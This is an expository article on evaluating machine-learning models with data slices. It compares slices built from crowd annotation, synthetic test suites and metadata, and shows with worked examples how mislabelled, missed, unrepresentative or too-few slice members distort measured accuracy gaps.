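# How data slices for model evaluation are obtained: human annotation, synthetic test suites and dataset metadata compared

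## What a data slice is and where slices come from

A data slice is a subset of test examples that share a stated property. Evaluators score a model separately on each slice because an average score can hide a weakness that affects only some inputs. For example, a toxicity classifier flags online comments that are rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion. It may classify nine in ten comments correctly and still wrongly flag many harmless comments that mention Muslims.

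*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets that test models on shifted or under-represented data, includes a toxicity test set of 133,782 comments on online articles. Crowd workers marked whether each comment was toxic and which demographic groups it mentioned. *WILDS* reports 90.2% overall accuracy for a small language model trained to balance its errors on toxic and harmless comments. The model correctly classified 92.6% of harmless comments that mention Christians, but only 80.7% of those that mention Muslims. Harmless comments that mention Muslims make up only 4% of the test set, so closing that gap would raise overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

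Evidence on newer systems is mixed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they flagged too much content related to Muslim, Jewish, Black and LGBTQIA+ people. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on sets of sentences in which only the name of the group changed. Under that control, most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared. However, two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, although all four models scored above 95% on average. Finding out whether a given classifier mistreats harmless comments about Muslims therefore requires testing it on a slice of such comments.

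### Slice membership and the task label

Each test example has two labels that are easy to confuse. The task label is the answer the tested model should give, here toxic or not toxic. Slice membership is whether the example belongs to the slice, here whether the comment mentions Muslims. In the *WILDS* test set, 6,982 comments mention Muslims, and 1,627 of them are toxic. The slice makes up 5.2% of the dataset, a share called its prevalence.

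The worry about harmless comments applies only to the other 5,355. *WILDS* splits every group by task label for this reason. Without the split, the model could be equally accurate on two groups while flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

Membership labels can be wrong too. Suppose an evaluator has no crowd workers and fills the slice with 5,000 comments found by a cheaper method. In the table below, the bottom row comes from the *WILDS* counts, and the 5,000 comments are invented for illustration.

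| | Mentions Muslims | Does not mention Muslims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the slice | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Left out of the slice | 2,482 | 126,300 | 128,782 |
| Total | 6,982 | 126,800 | 133,782 |

Slice precision is the share of examples in the slice that belong there, here 4,500 of 5,000, or 90%. Slice recall is the share of all true members that the slice contains, here 4,500 of 6,982, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 75% here.

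F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low when either precision or recall is low. A method that put every comment in the slice would have 100% recall and 5.2% precision. Its F1 score would be about 10%, while the ordinary average of the two would be 53%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a method identifies slice members, because most comments do not mention Muslims and a method that returned an empty slice would still classify about 95% of them correctly.

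Evaluators also use "precision" and "recall" for the tested model's performance. Slice precision and slice recall describe only how well someone selected the examples for the slice.

### Three meanings of "group"

A slice for Muslims could contain comments that mention Muslims, photographs of Muslims, or comments that Muslims wrote. These are different sets of examples, and a model's score on one does not establish how well it performs on the others.

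*WILDS* deliberately uses the first meaning. It aims for a model that does not associate mentions of being Black, for instance, with toxicity, whoever wrote the comment. This suits anonymous discussions, where an evaluator has only the text. However, *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which tests a statistical method on the same kind of comment data, points out that a toxic comment with an identity label may not target that identity. A comment that insults a senator over a speech to Muslim voters is toxic and mentions Muslims, but it targets the senator.

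With images, the group usually refers to the person pictured. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties in photographs of celebrities, using training data in which they had deliberately correlated neckties with eyeglasses. The model was correct for 99.1% of people without neckties, but for only 51.9% of those who wore eyeglasses. Because they built the model to fail in this way, the gap shows how much an average can conceal, but not how often such failures occur. Eyeglasses are easy to check, but for gender or ethnicity, someone looking at a photograph can record only a perceived attribute, a label that may differ from what the person would report.

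The third meaning concerns authors and users. *WILDS* cites earlier studies in which language software performed worse on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English, even at identifying a text's language. A comment about a bus timetable written in African-American Vernacular English mentions no demographic group, so a slice built from mentions excludes it, and testing on that slice won't detect any mistreatment of its author.

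One meaning of a term sometimes carries information about another, but an evaluator cannot count on it. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested this for gender in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*. They trained separate classifiers for the gender of the speaker, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. The speaker classifier was 78.2% accurate on its own task but 47.0% accurate, about the same as a coin toss, on the gender of the person spoken about. The classifier for the person spoken about was 70.4% accurate on its own task, 67.8% on the speaker's gender and 44.4% on the gender of the person spoken to.

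A low rate of false alarms on comments that mention Muslims does not establish that the toxicity classifier treats Muslim commenters fairly. The slice excludes a Muslim user's complaint about parking fees and may well include a non-Muslim's remark about mosques.

### Why membership is usually missing

Slicing takes little work when the property is already a column in a table. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with sixteen loan applicants, whose records include sex, age and ethnicity. The model predicts repayment correctly for thirteen of them, or 81%. Grouping the same rows by sex gives an accuracy of 67% for the nine men and 100% for the seven women, with no further labelling. Groups this small only illustrate the arithmetic. Comments and photographs have no such columns, so someone has to create the slicing attributes first.

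Dataset builders collect task labels because they cannot train or score a model without them. Membership labels, which record whether an example belongs to a group, take extra work for every group someone might later ask about. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments with toxicity labels but had raters mark the identities mentioned in only 450,000 of them.

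Often nobody knows which group matters until errors appear. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a practitioner who sees a toxicity classifier flag a few harmless comments about Muslims and wants to know whether the pattern holds more widely. The test data were assembled earlier for another purpose, so they are unlikely to have the label needed to check this.

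People tend to slice data by whatever is easy. Yang and colleagues examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a platform for sharing model evaluations, and found 17 kinds of slicing criterion. Almost all relied on existing annotations, such as the language of a text, or on simple programs that measured properties such as its length. But many questions about model behaviour do not reduce to such programs. Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of the 41 behaviours in an earlier set of tests for language models were hard to capture this way.

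### What a keyword search finds

An evaluator without membership labels might search the text for the group's name. For the toxicity example, the search would return every comment containing "muslim" or "islam" but miss comments that convey the subject in other words. Borkan and colleagues give "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god" as examples of references to identity that a search for identity terms misses.

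Yang and colleagues measured the problem on 196 hotel-review test cases, some of which concerned the hotel's location. A search for the word "location" found 5.9% of the relevant examples, roughly two out of 33. They then read 30% of the relevant examples and wrote a longer pattern based on them: "location", "walk", "far from", "close to", "neighborhood" or "near". It found 65%. That figure overstates the pattern's recall, since they tuned the pattern on some of the same examples that they used to score it. It also measures only recall. A longer pattern can find more members but lose precision, because "near" also matches "nearly" and "walk" would match a walk-in shower.

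The exact percentages should not be applied to other slices. The set is tiny, people wrote its examples as test cases, and "location" is an unusually bad search term, because guests tend to write that the beach was five minutes away instead of using the word. Text about Muslims probably names them far more often. The reason for the failure does apply to other slices, because a search matches only the wording of an example, and its meaning determines whether it belongs in the slice.

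Which examples belong in a slice depends on how the evaluator has stated the property. Yang and colleagues count a comment about Turkey's ruling party as related to Muslims, though a stricter reader would say that it does not mention them. "Mentions Muslims" and "relates to Muslims" define different slices, and nobody can calculate the recall of either until the evaluator chooses between them.

### Three sources of slices

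Information about which examples belong to a slice can come from three sources. Human annotators can read existing examples and mark the ones that belong. Someone can create a synthetic test suite, a set of test cases made for the evaluation, and choose the slice for each case before writing it. Or the evaluator can use metadata, which is information recorded when the data were collected, such as the product category of a review.

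In all three cases, the evaluator names the group first and then measures the model's error on it. In automatic slice discovery, an algorithm first searches the data for groups on which the model makes many errors, and the groups are named afterwards.

Yang and colleagues needed slices with known members to test a tool that uses language models to fill slices, and they drew on all three sources. In explaining their choice they set out a trade-off:

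- Slices from human labels are the most realistic, but they contain mistakes and subjective judgements, and their high cost makes them hard to find.
- Synthetic cases are accurate by construction, because their creators made them for a particular group, but they can be less realistic.
- Metadata is already there, but its categories can overlap in meaning, which leaves some true members outside the slice. Clothes and sports goods are their example.

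Yang and colleagues offered this claim as a reason for selecting datasets and did not measure the three sources against one another, so it still needs to be tested. Parts of it also need to be stated more precisely.

A slice's realism depends on how closely its examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, not on how those examples were labeled. Customers wrote the product reviews that are grouped by metadata, and readers wrote the comments that annotators sort, so human labels have no clear advantage over metadata in realism. The main difference is between collected text and text made for a test.

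A realistic test set also matches the proportions found in real data. In the *WILDS* test set, 23% of the comments that mention Muslims are toxic. Borkan and colleagues used a synthetic set of 77,000 sentences, exactly half of them toxic, and warned that such sets may give inaccurate results for real use. When they tested the same classifiers on real comments, scores were lower and varied more between groups. But the groups with the worst results were broadly the same in both sets. A synthetic suite may therefore correctly identify the group with the worst results but misstate how bad those results are.

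"Accurate by construction" also has limits. If a person writes a sentence with a blank and fills it with "Muslims", there is little doubt that the sentence mentions Muslims. But the task label can still be disputed, since the writer may call a sentence harmless when other readers would not. When a generative model writes the sentence, even its membership in the slice depends on whether the model followed its instructions.

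## How errors in a slice distort the measured performance

The accuracy measured on a slice can differ from the model's true accuracy on the group it represents for four reasons. The slice may include examples from outside the group, leave out examples that belong to it, contain members in the wrong proportions, or contain too few members for a reliable estimate. Each error can be calculated for slices from annotators, test suites or metadata.

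### Wrong members

Suppose a toxicity classifier is right on 75% of harmless comments that mention Muslims and on 93% of other harmless comments, a gap of 18 percentage points. An evaluator builds a slice with a precision of 60%, so four in ten of its comments do not mention Muslims. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes, the classifier is right on 93% of those four in ten. The measured accuracy is then a weighted average:

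measured accuracy = p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0 = 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 82.2%

If a slice has precision p, and a model's accuracy is a1 on true members and a0 on non-members, its measured accuracy on the slice is p·a1 + (1 − p)·a0. This is p·(a0 − a1) below a0, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by p. At a precision of 0.6, a true gap of 18 points is measured as 10.8.

This calculation compares the slice with true non-members, but evaluators often compare it with the rest of the dataset, which contains the members they missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) studies how labels from language models distort statistical comparisons. It shows that in this case the true gap is multiplied by a factor equal to slice precision minus the share of missed members among the remaining examples. If precision is 90% and 2% of the remaining comments are missed members, the factor is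 0.88, and a true gap of 18 points is measured as about 15.8.

Wrongly included examples distort measured performance most when the group is rare. Suppose an annotator finds 80% of a group's members and wrongly includes only 2% of non-members. If the group makes up 5% of the data, slice precision (the share of the slice that belongs to the group) is 68%. If the group makes up 0.5%, precision falls to 17%, and a true performance gap of 18 points between members and non-members is measured as 3 points.

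Farahat's data on job advertisements show the same effect. Judged against the employer's own "remote" field, a language model wrongly marked 10 of 3,502 on-site jobs (0.3%) as remote among the advertisements where remote work was rarest. Those ten made up 38% of the 26 jobs it marked as remote. Where remote work was most common, the model wrongly marked 2.3% of on-site jobs, but they made up only 7% of the jobs it marked as remote. An audit of the advertisement texts found that 86% of the apparent mistakes were remote jobs, so most of the errors were in the metadata.

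If labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, wrongly assigned examples can hide a performance gap between groups but cannot create one. The distortion grows with the true gap. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) therefore recommends trusting the measured gap only when the group labels are good and the true gap is small, but an evaluator rarely knows this beforehand.

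### Missed members

Low recall does harm when the missed members differ from the found ones. Suppose a slice contains 60% of a group's members and nothing else. The classifier is right on 85% of the found members and 70% of the missed ones. Its accuracy on the complete group is 79%, but the evaluator measures 85%. With r for recall:

error = (1 − r) × (accuracy on found members − accuracy on missed members) = 0.4 × 0.15 = 6 points

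If the slice contained a random 60% of the members, the error would average zero.

A slice rarely contains a random sample of the group. Examples that refer to the group indirectly are hard to find, and often hard for the tested model too, because it reads the same text. In Farahat's data, the language model missed 55% of the remote jobs. The advertisements it missed were about twice as long as those it found and mentioned remote work in the middle or at the end.

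Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found a similar pattern when they asked language models to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for 62% of the names a surname-based tool had classified correctly, and 98% of those answers were right. It gave a usable answer for only 31% of the names the tool had misclassified, and 58% of those answers were right. A slice built from Haiku's answers would mostly contain people who are also easy for other classifiers to classify.

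Errors in a slice can also make measured performance too low. A toxicity classifier that has learned to associate the word "Muslim" with abuse will raise false alarms on comments that contain the word. A keyword search for "Muslim" finds those comments but misses ones that refer to Muslims indirectly, which the classifier may handle well. If it does, the slice understates the classifier's accuracy on comments about Muslims.

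Slice discovery algorithms can produce an extreme version of this error, because they select examples partly by whether the model gets them wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from such samples. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and produced 60 slices, 20 with each of two discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and 20 by randomly sampling the model's errors.

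Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, with 20 photographs from each. For every slice, they described a group of photographs on which they thought the model failed, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

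Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough photographs to be checked, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Slices that looked coherent were no more reliable. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

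Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group on which the model does well overall. For example, if a model recognises the train in 180 of 200 snowy photographs, its accuracy on snowy photographs is 90%, but a slice containing only the 20 failures shows an accuracy of 0%. The slice still has perfect precision because every photograph in it shows snow.

The study was small, and its check may have a milder form of the same problem. The researchers tested each description on photographs that a program ranked most similar to it, and these may be the most obvious members of the group.

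### When labelling errors follow the model's errors

The formula for wrong members assumed that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Without that assumption, the measured accuracy is:

p × (accuracy on found members) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on wrongly included examples)

The table applies this to a slice with 60% precision and 60% recall. In every row, the classifier's true accuracy is 75% on the group and 93% on non-members, so the true gap is 18 points.

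| | Found members | Missed members | Wrongly included | Measured accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated | 75% | 75% | 93% | 82.2% | 10.8 points |
| Wrongly included examples are hard | 75% | 75% | 70% | 73.0% | 20.0 points |
| Found members are easy | 81% | 66% | 93% | 85.8% | 7.2 points |
| Both | 81% | 66% | 70% | 76.6% | 16.4 points |

The second row could arise if an annotator mistakes comments about Sikhs for comments about Muslims and the classifier treats both alike. The measured gap is then larger than the true gap. In the last row, the measured gap is close to the true gap only because two errors nearly cancel. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) identifies conditions under which errors cancel in a related problem, but an evaluator who lacks true membership labels cannot tell whether this has happened.

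Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, tested how errors in gender labels distort a measured performance gap. They compared how often an income-prediction model recognised high earners among men and women. The true gap was 11.5 points. They then replaced people's recorded gender with guesses from seven other models, whose accuracy ranged only from 82.7% to 84.5%. The measured gaps ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points. Six of the seven were too large, although errors unrelated to the income model's predictions would tend to shrink the gap. The least accurate of the seven models gave the best estimate, 12.0 points. A labeller's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error in the measured gap.

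The assumption of unrelated errors is most plausible when the labeller makes random mistakes, as crowd workers sometimes do, or uses different information from the tested model. It is least plausible when the labeller and the tested model are both language models reading the same text.

Farahat's study of remote jobs, which measured pay rather than accuracy, shows how much labelling errors can distort a result when they are related to the outcome being measured. Remote jobs paid about 15% more than comparable on-site jobs, but the estimate based on a language model's labels was only about 9%. Nearly all the jobs the model marked as remote were remote, so a check of slice precision would have found no problem. But the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it found. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two thirds of the error disappeared.

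The same labeller can understate one gap between groups and overstate another. In the voter data of Pipal and colleagues, White voters were 52.9 points less likely than Black voters to be registered Democrats. Treating each tool's most likely category as fact understated that gap by 36% to 65%. But Haiku's labels overstated the 4.3-year difference in average age by 6.0 years. About 4.4 of those 6.0 years came from voters left unlabelled, because Haiku often returned "Unknown" for older Black voters.

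Errors in the task label can also distort a slice if the evaluated model is likely to make the same errors. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared the toxicity classifier Perspective with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly mark a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. If an evaluator used Perspective to select the harmless comments for a slice, the selection would leave out many that another toxicity classifier is also likely to flag. The evaluator would then underestimate how often that classifier raises false alarms.

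Wrong members are much easier to detect than missed ones. An evaluator can estimate precision by reading a sample of the slice. Estimating recall requires reading examples outside the slice, and if 0.2% of those are missed members, the evaluator must read about 500 to find one. A small sample of human labels can help correct the measured performance statistically.

### Unrepresentative members

Even with perfect membership labels, a slice can give the wrong accuracy if it contains different kinds of example in the wrong proportions. Accuracy on a group is a weighted sum, in which each kind of example counts according to its share:

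accuracy = (share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of short, plain comments about a group and 70% of long ones. If 30% of the comments it classifies in use are short, its overall accuracy is 77.5%. On a test suite where 80% of the comments are short, its measured accuracy is 90%, 12.5 points too high.

Wrong proportions can also change which of two models looks better. Pipal and colleagues tested tools on 300 political science authors, chosen to include many hard cases. Haiku's inferences about race matched a research assistant's judgement for 89.5% of the authors it labelled, compared with 80.3% for a surname-based tool. Haiku's advantage came from the large share of hard cases, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results to reflect the full population of about 197,000 cited authors, with Haiku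 at 94.3% and the surname-based tool at 94.6%.

To weight results this way, the evaluator must know the true proportions and have enough examples of every kind. Weighting cannot show how the classifier handles long comments if the suite contains none, and if it contains only ten, those ten would determine 70% of the result in the example above. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, warn that weighting real test data gives noisy estimates for this reason.

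Missed members also change the proportions within a slice. Better labelling can recover them because they are already in the dataset, but it cannot supply kinds of example that nobody collected or wrote.

### Too few members

A slice that makes up 0.5% of 6,000 examples has 30 members. If the model gets 25 of them right, its measured accuracy is 83%, and the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

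±1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 30) ≈ ±13 points

The approximation is rough for so few examples, but Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a similarly wide interval of 66% to 93%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many slice members. Narrowing it to ±3 points requires about 590 members, which at this prevalence means collecting nearly 120,000 examples.

Whether the slice really has a lower accuracy than the rest is a separate question, and Fisher's exact test answers it without the approximation. Suppose the model makes 5 errors on the 30 members and 418 on the other 5,970 examples, an accuracy of 93%. The test keeps the totals fixed and assumes that membership has no bearing on errors, so the 30 members are like a random draw from all 6,000 examples. The probability that such a draw contains exactly k of the 423 errors is:

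C(423, k) × C(5,577, 30 − k) ÷ C(6,000, 30)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probabilities of five or more errors add up to about 6%, so a gap of almost 10 points is not quite significant at the conventional 5% level. The model may still be worse on the group, but 30 examples are too few to establish it.

Evaluators sometimes have to choose between a small, clean slice and a larger one that includes some wrong members. If the true gap is again 18 points, a slice of 30 correctly labelled members would give a gap of about 18 ± 15 points. A slice of 300 with 60% precision would give 10.8 ± 4.3 points if the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors. The larger slice gives stronger evidence that a gap exists but a worse estimate of its size.

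More data reduces only this fourth error. If a slice has wrong or unrepresentative members, a larger sample produces a narrower interval around the wrong value. Farahat drew 200 new samples from the job data, each as large as the original, and the uncorrected 95% interval missed the true value in all 200.

Small groups are especially problematic because models are often less reliable on them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) switches to Bayesian intervals for groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black women. These intervals represent the uncertainty properly but do not remove it. Van Breugel and colleagues instead use a generative model to enlarge small groups.

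### False alarms from testing many slices

A 5% threshold allows a false alarm in one of every 20 tests of slices with no real problem. An evaluator who tests 20 such slices has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 slices, the threshold becomes 0.25%. The slice of 30 would then need eight errors (73% accuracy) to count as significant, so most gaps smaller than 20 points would go undetected.

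Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, argue that evaluators should test fewer slices and choose them better. Their system asks a language model to propose groups on which a model is likely to fail, then checks each proposal against the data. For one medical model, it proposed patients aged 72 or over and patients with several other illnesses. Accuracy for the older patients differed from the average by 19 points, but the data did not support the second proposal.

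The system was compared with tools that search through combinations of columns. On British prostate cancer records, it found an average of 9.45 slices, out of a maximum of ten, whose accuracy on new patients differed significantly from the average. After a Bonferroni correction, 8.85 remained. Slicefinder, one of the search tools, found an average of 3.85 such slices, and 2.70 remained after the correction.

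In a simulation, a model was made to fail on three of five groups. The proposed system overlooked 38% of the failures, while another search tool, Sliceline, overlooked 70%. The simulated data had columns such as race, gender and age, which a language model would readily suggest as groups to test. The proposed system's advantage may be smaller when nobody suspects the failing group.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows that chance differences in error rate can look large. The study used about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 115 questions about long documents to look for patterns, and the rest to check them. In the first half, for 20 of 34 candidate properties, questions with the property had an error rate at least ten percentage points higher or lower than the remaining questions. Only one of these 20 differences passed an exact test on its own, and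 it shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half.

That property also failed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. The procedure sorts the p-values of all L slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r ÷ L, and flags the first r slices. Here q is the share of false alarms the evaluator will accept among the flagged slices. Recent work on auditing many groups, including *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), combines the same procedure with new tests for each group.

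A slice may have a serious problem even if no statistical test confirms it. Repantis and colleagues simulated an audit of 160 examples with one real difference of 15 points between two groups of roughly equal size. Their method, which compares each pattern with randomly shuffled ones, confirmed the difference in only 8.7% of simulations. The difference had to reach about 36 points before the method confirmed it 80% of the time.

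### Which error to expect from each source

The main problem with human annotation is likely to be that slices have too few members, because people may have to read hundreds of examples to find each member of a rare group. Even careful annotators can also fill a rare slice with members that don't belong there, as in the example with a 2% error rate.

Test suites written by hand or filled from templates can be as large as their creators like. Their main weakness is probably unrepresentative examples, because the writers decide which kinds of sentence to include and how many of each. Suites from generative models share this weakness and can also contain examples that don't belong in the slice.

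Metadata slices are often large and come from real use, so their main problem is probably that they leave out examples that belong in them. For instance, if sportswear is listed only under sports goods, the accuracy measured on clothes will be wrong when the model handles sportswear differently from other clothes.

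## Human annotation: crowd workers assign examples to groups

Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a platform that hosted reader discussions on news websites until it closed in 2017. Crowd workers marked the groups mentioned in about 450,000 of these comments. *WILDS* uses these labels for its slices of comments about Muslims and Christians.

### From a comment to a slice

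Borkan and colleagues showed each worker a comment and a set of questions, such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" Under each question, the worker ticked every identity the comment mentioned, from a fixed list. The list has 23 entries: seven for religion and four each for gender, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, and disability. Each category includes an "other" option.

Borkan and colleagues chose the identities on the list so that workers could label them accurately and each would have enough examples. But an evaluator can slice only by these categories. Comments about Sikhs, Jains and Taoists all fall under "other religion", and separating them means reading them all again.

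Several workers answer for each comment, and they do not always agree. The Civil Comments dataset records the share of workers who ticked each identity. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) counts a comment as a member of the slice if that share is above 0.5. Ten workers rated each comment for toxicity, and more than 100 rated some of them.

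A threshold other than 0.5 would produce a different slice. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, 500 mention Muslims. The word "Muslim" appears in 400 of these, and workers tick the box for them 90% of the time. The other 100 refer to Muslims indirectly, for instance by giving a mosque's opening hours, and workers tick the box 40% of the time. Another 500 comments are about related subjects, such as elections in Arab countries, and workers tick the box by mistake 20% of the time. For the remaining 9,000, they do so 1% of the time. Five workers read each comment and make their mistakes independently.

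| Ticks required | Members found | Wrongly included | Slice precision | Slice recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 492 | 777 | 39% | 98% |
| At least 2 | 466 | 140 | 77% | 93% |
| At least 3 (more than half) | 428 | 29 | 94% | 86% |
| All 5 | 237 | 0 | almost 100% | 47% |

If one tick is enough to include a comment, more than half of the wrongly included comments come from the 9,000 unrelated ones, even though a worker wrongly ticks only one in a hundred of them. Requiring a majority removes nearly all of these errors, but it also removes most of the indirect mentions. The slice then keeps 397 of the 400 comments that contain the word "Muslim" but only 32 of the 100 that refer to Muslims indirectly.

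The majority slice therefore overrepresents direct mentions, which make up 80% of the group but 93% of the members found. If a toxicity classifier is right on 75% of direct mentions and 90% of indirect ones, its accuracy is 78% on the whole group and about 76% on the members found. The error is small here because indirect mentions are a small part of the group. It could be much larger for a property that writers usually imply rather than state, such as a mental illness.

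A threshold can leave a category almost empty. Workers also marked whether comments were severely toxic, but Duchêne and colleagues found that only 13 of almost two million comments passed the 0.5 threshold, so they dropped the category. Because the dataset keeps the share of workers who chose each label, an evaluator can score a model at two or three thresholds and see whether the result depends on the borderline comments.

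### Which comments the workers read

A random sample of comments contains few examples from a rare group, so Borkan and colleagues used models trained on earlier rounds of identity labels to choose some of the comments to show workers.

The labelled comments are therefore real text but not a random sample, so their proportions cannot be assumed to hold for the whole collection. Workers found 53,429 comments that mention women, about 12% of the 450,000 they labelled. If none of the unlabelled comments mentioned women, the share in the whole collection would be 3%. The true share is probably between these two figures, but it cannot be determined from the labels alone.

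Preselection can also change which kinds of comments end up in a slice. A model trained on earlier labels is good at finding comments that resemble those workers have already assigned to a group, so comments that refer to the group in an unusual way are less likely to reach a worker. Weighting could correct the mix if the dataset recorded each comment's chance of selection, but Borkan and colleagues don't report these figures.

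Some slices stay small even with this help. The collection has 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, about 21% of them toxic, and 1,291 that mention heterosexual people, about 23% of them toxic. That leaves 1,967 and 997 non-toxic comments for measuring false alarms, before the split into training and test data. Duchêne and colleagues compared models only on identities with more than 500 comments in the test set.

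### Forty comments that the crowd labels left out

Yang and colleagues used the crowd labels as the correct answers when they tested their tool, which uses a language model to fill slices. The tool did badly on some groups. Its most accurate automatic version had F1 scores of 30% for comments about men, 43% for women, 41% for gay people and 51% for Christians, mainly because of low precision.

To find out why, they read 40 comments that the model had included in these four slices but the crowd labels had not, and judged that 24 belonged there. Many of the 24 referred to the group indirectly, with words such as "Pride" for gay people or "scripture" and "church" for Christians.

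Errors like these can make a good labeller look poor. If the crowd labels put a slice's precision at 30%, and 60% of the supposed mistakes are really members, the true precision is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%

That correction should not be applied to other slices, and even for these four it does not deserve much confidence. With 40 comments, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 45% to 74%. The comments came from slices chosen for their low precision, and crowd labels may be better for groups that people usually mention by name. On the same data, the tool's F1 score was 73% for Muslims and 79% for white people.

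The judges had also built the tool, and they knew that the model had put every comment they were judging in the slice. Outside readers who saw a mixture of cases, without knowing who had chosen each one, would give stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues did not examine comments that the workers had put in the slice and the model had left out, so the audit gives no estimate of how many comments the workers wrongly included. It also cannot identify comments that belonged in the slice but were missed by both the workers and the model.

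Part of the disagreement may arise because a text can relate to a group without mentioning it. Yang and colleagues' standard prompt is about whether a text is "related to" a group, but the workers had to say which identities it references. A careful worker could therefore leave "Christian" unticked for a complaint about the cost of a church roof.

A simpler explanation for some of the 24 may be that workers were never shown the comments. In Yang and colleagues' random sample of 6,000 comments, 2.5% mention men and 2.9% mention women according to the crowd labels. Borkan and colleagues' counts give about 10% and 12% among the comments that workers labelled for identity. Divided by all 1.8 million comments, the same counts give 2.5% and 3.0%. The sample therefore seems to come from the whole collection, with every comment that lacked identity labels treated as a non-member.

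This cannot explain everything, because the tool's high scores for some groups suggest that preselection sent most of those groups' examples to the workers. Still, anyone who slices the full collection should check whether an empty identity field means that no worker ticked the box or that no worker reviewed the example.

### Labelling people in photographs

Someone has to mark where each person is in a photograph before anyone can describe them, and may miss some people. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) found in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* that this had happened in Open Images, a collection of about nine million pictures.

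In the original procedure, an image classifier proposed labels such as "person" or "woman". Workers confirmed or rejected these labels, and other workers drew boxes only for the most specific ones that remained. For a photograph of a woman and several men in suits, the classifier proposed "person" and "woman" but not "man", so workers drew a box around the woman but not the men. In a wedding picture, they drew one around the bride but not the groom.

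For a new set of labels called MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), workers drew a box around every visible person in 100,000 of these images and described each person. About 30% of the images gained boxes, and the total number of boxes rose from 357,870 to 454,331. The number of people labelled feminine rose by 32% and the number labelled masculine by 21%, and images with missing boxes were more strongly associated with women. A slice of women made from the old labels would have had lower recall than a slice of men.

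Two other sets of labels cover fewer people in more detail. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) labels gender and skin colour for people in COCO, a widely used set of captioned everyday photographs. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) labels 13 attributes, including hair type and age group, for people who fit one of 52 descriptions such as nurse or guitarist.

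| | MIAP | COCO labels | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 454,331 | 28,315 | 49,551 |
| Who gets a label | Everyone visible | People whose box covers at least 5,500 pixels | People who fit one of 52 descriptions |
| Gender options | Predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | Male, female, unsure | More stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, outside the binary, cannot be determined |
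| Raters per person | Not reported | Three | Three for skin tone, one for the rest |
| Check on raters | Written guidance and example pictures | Hidden gold-standard images | Training test against a golden set |
| Gender undecided | 40% | 29% | 11% |

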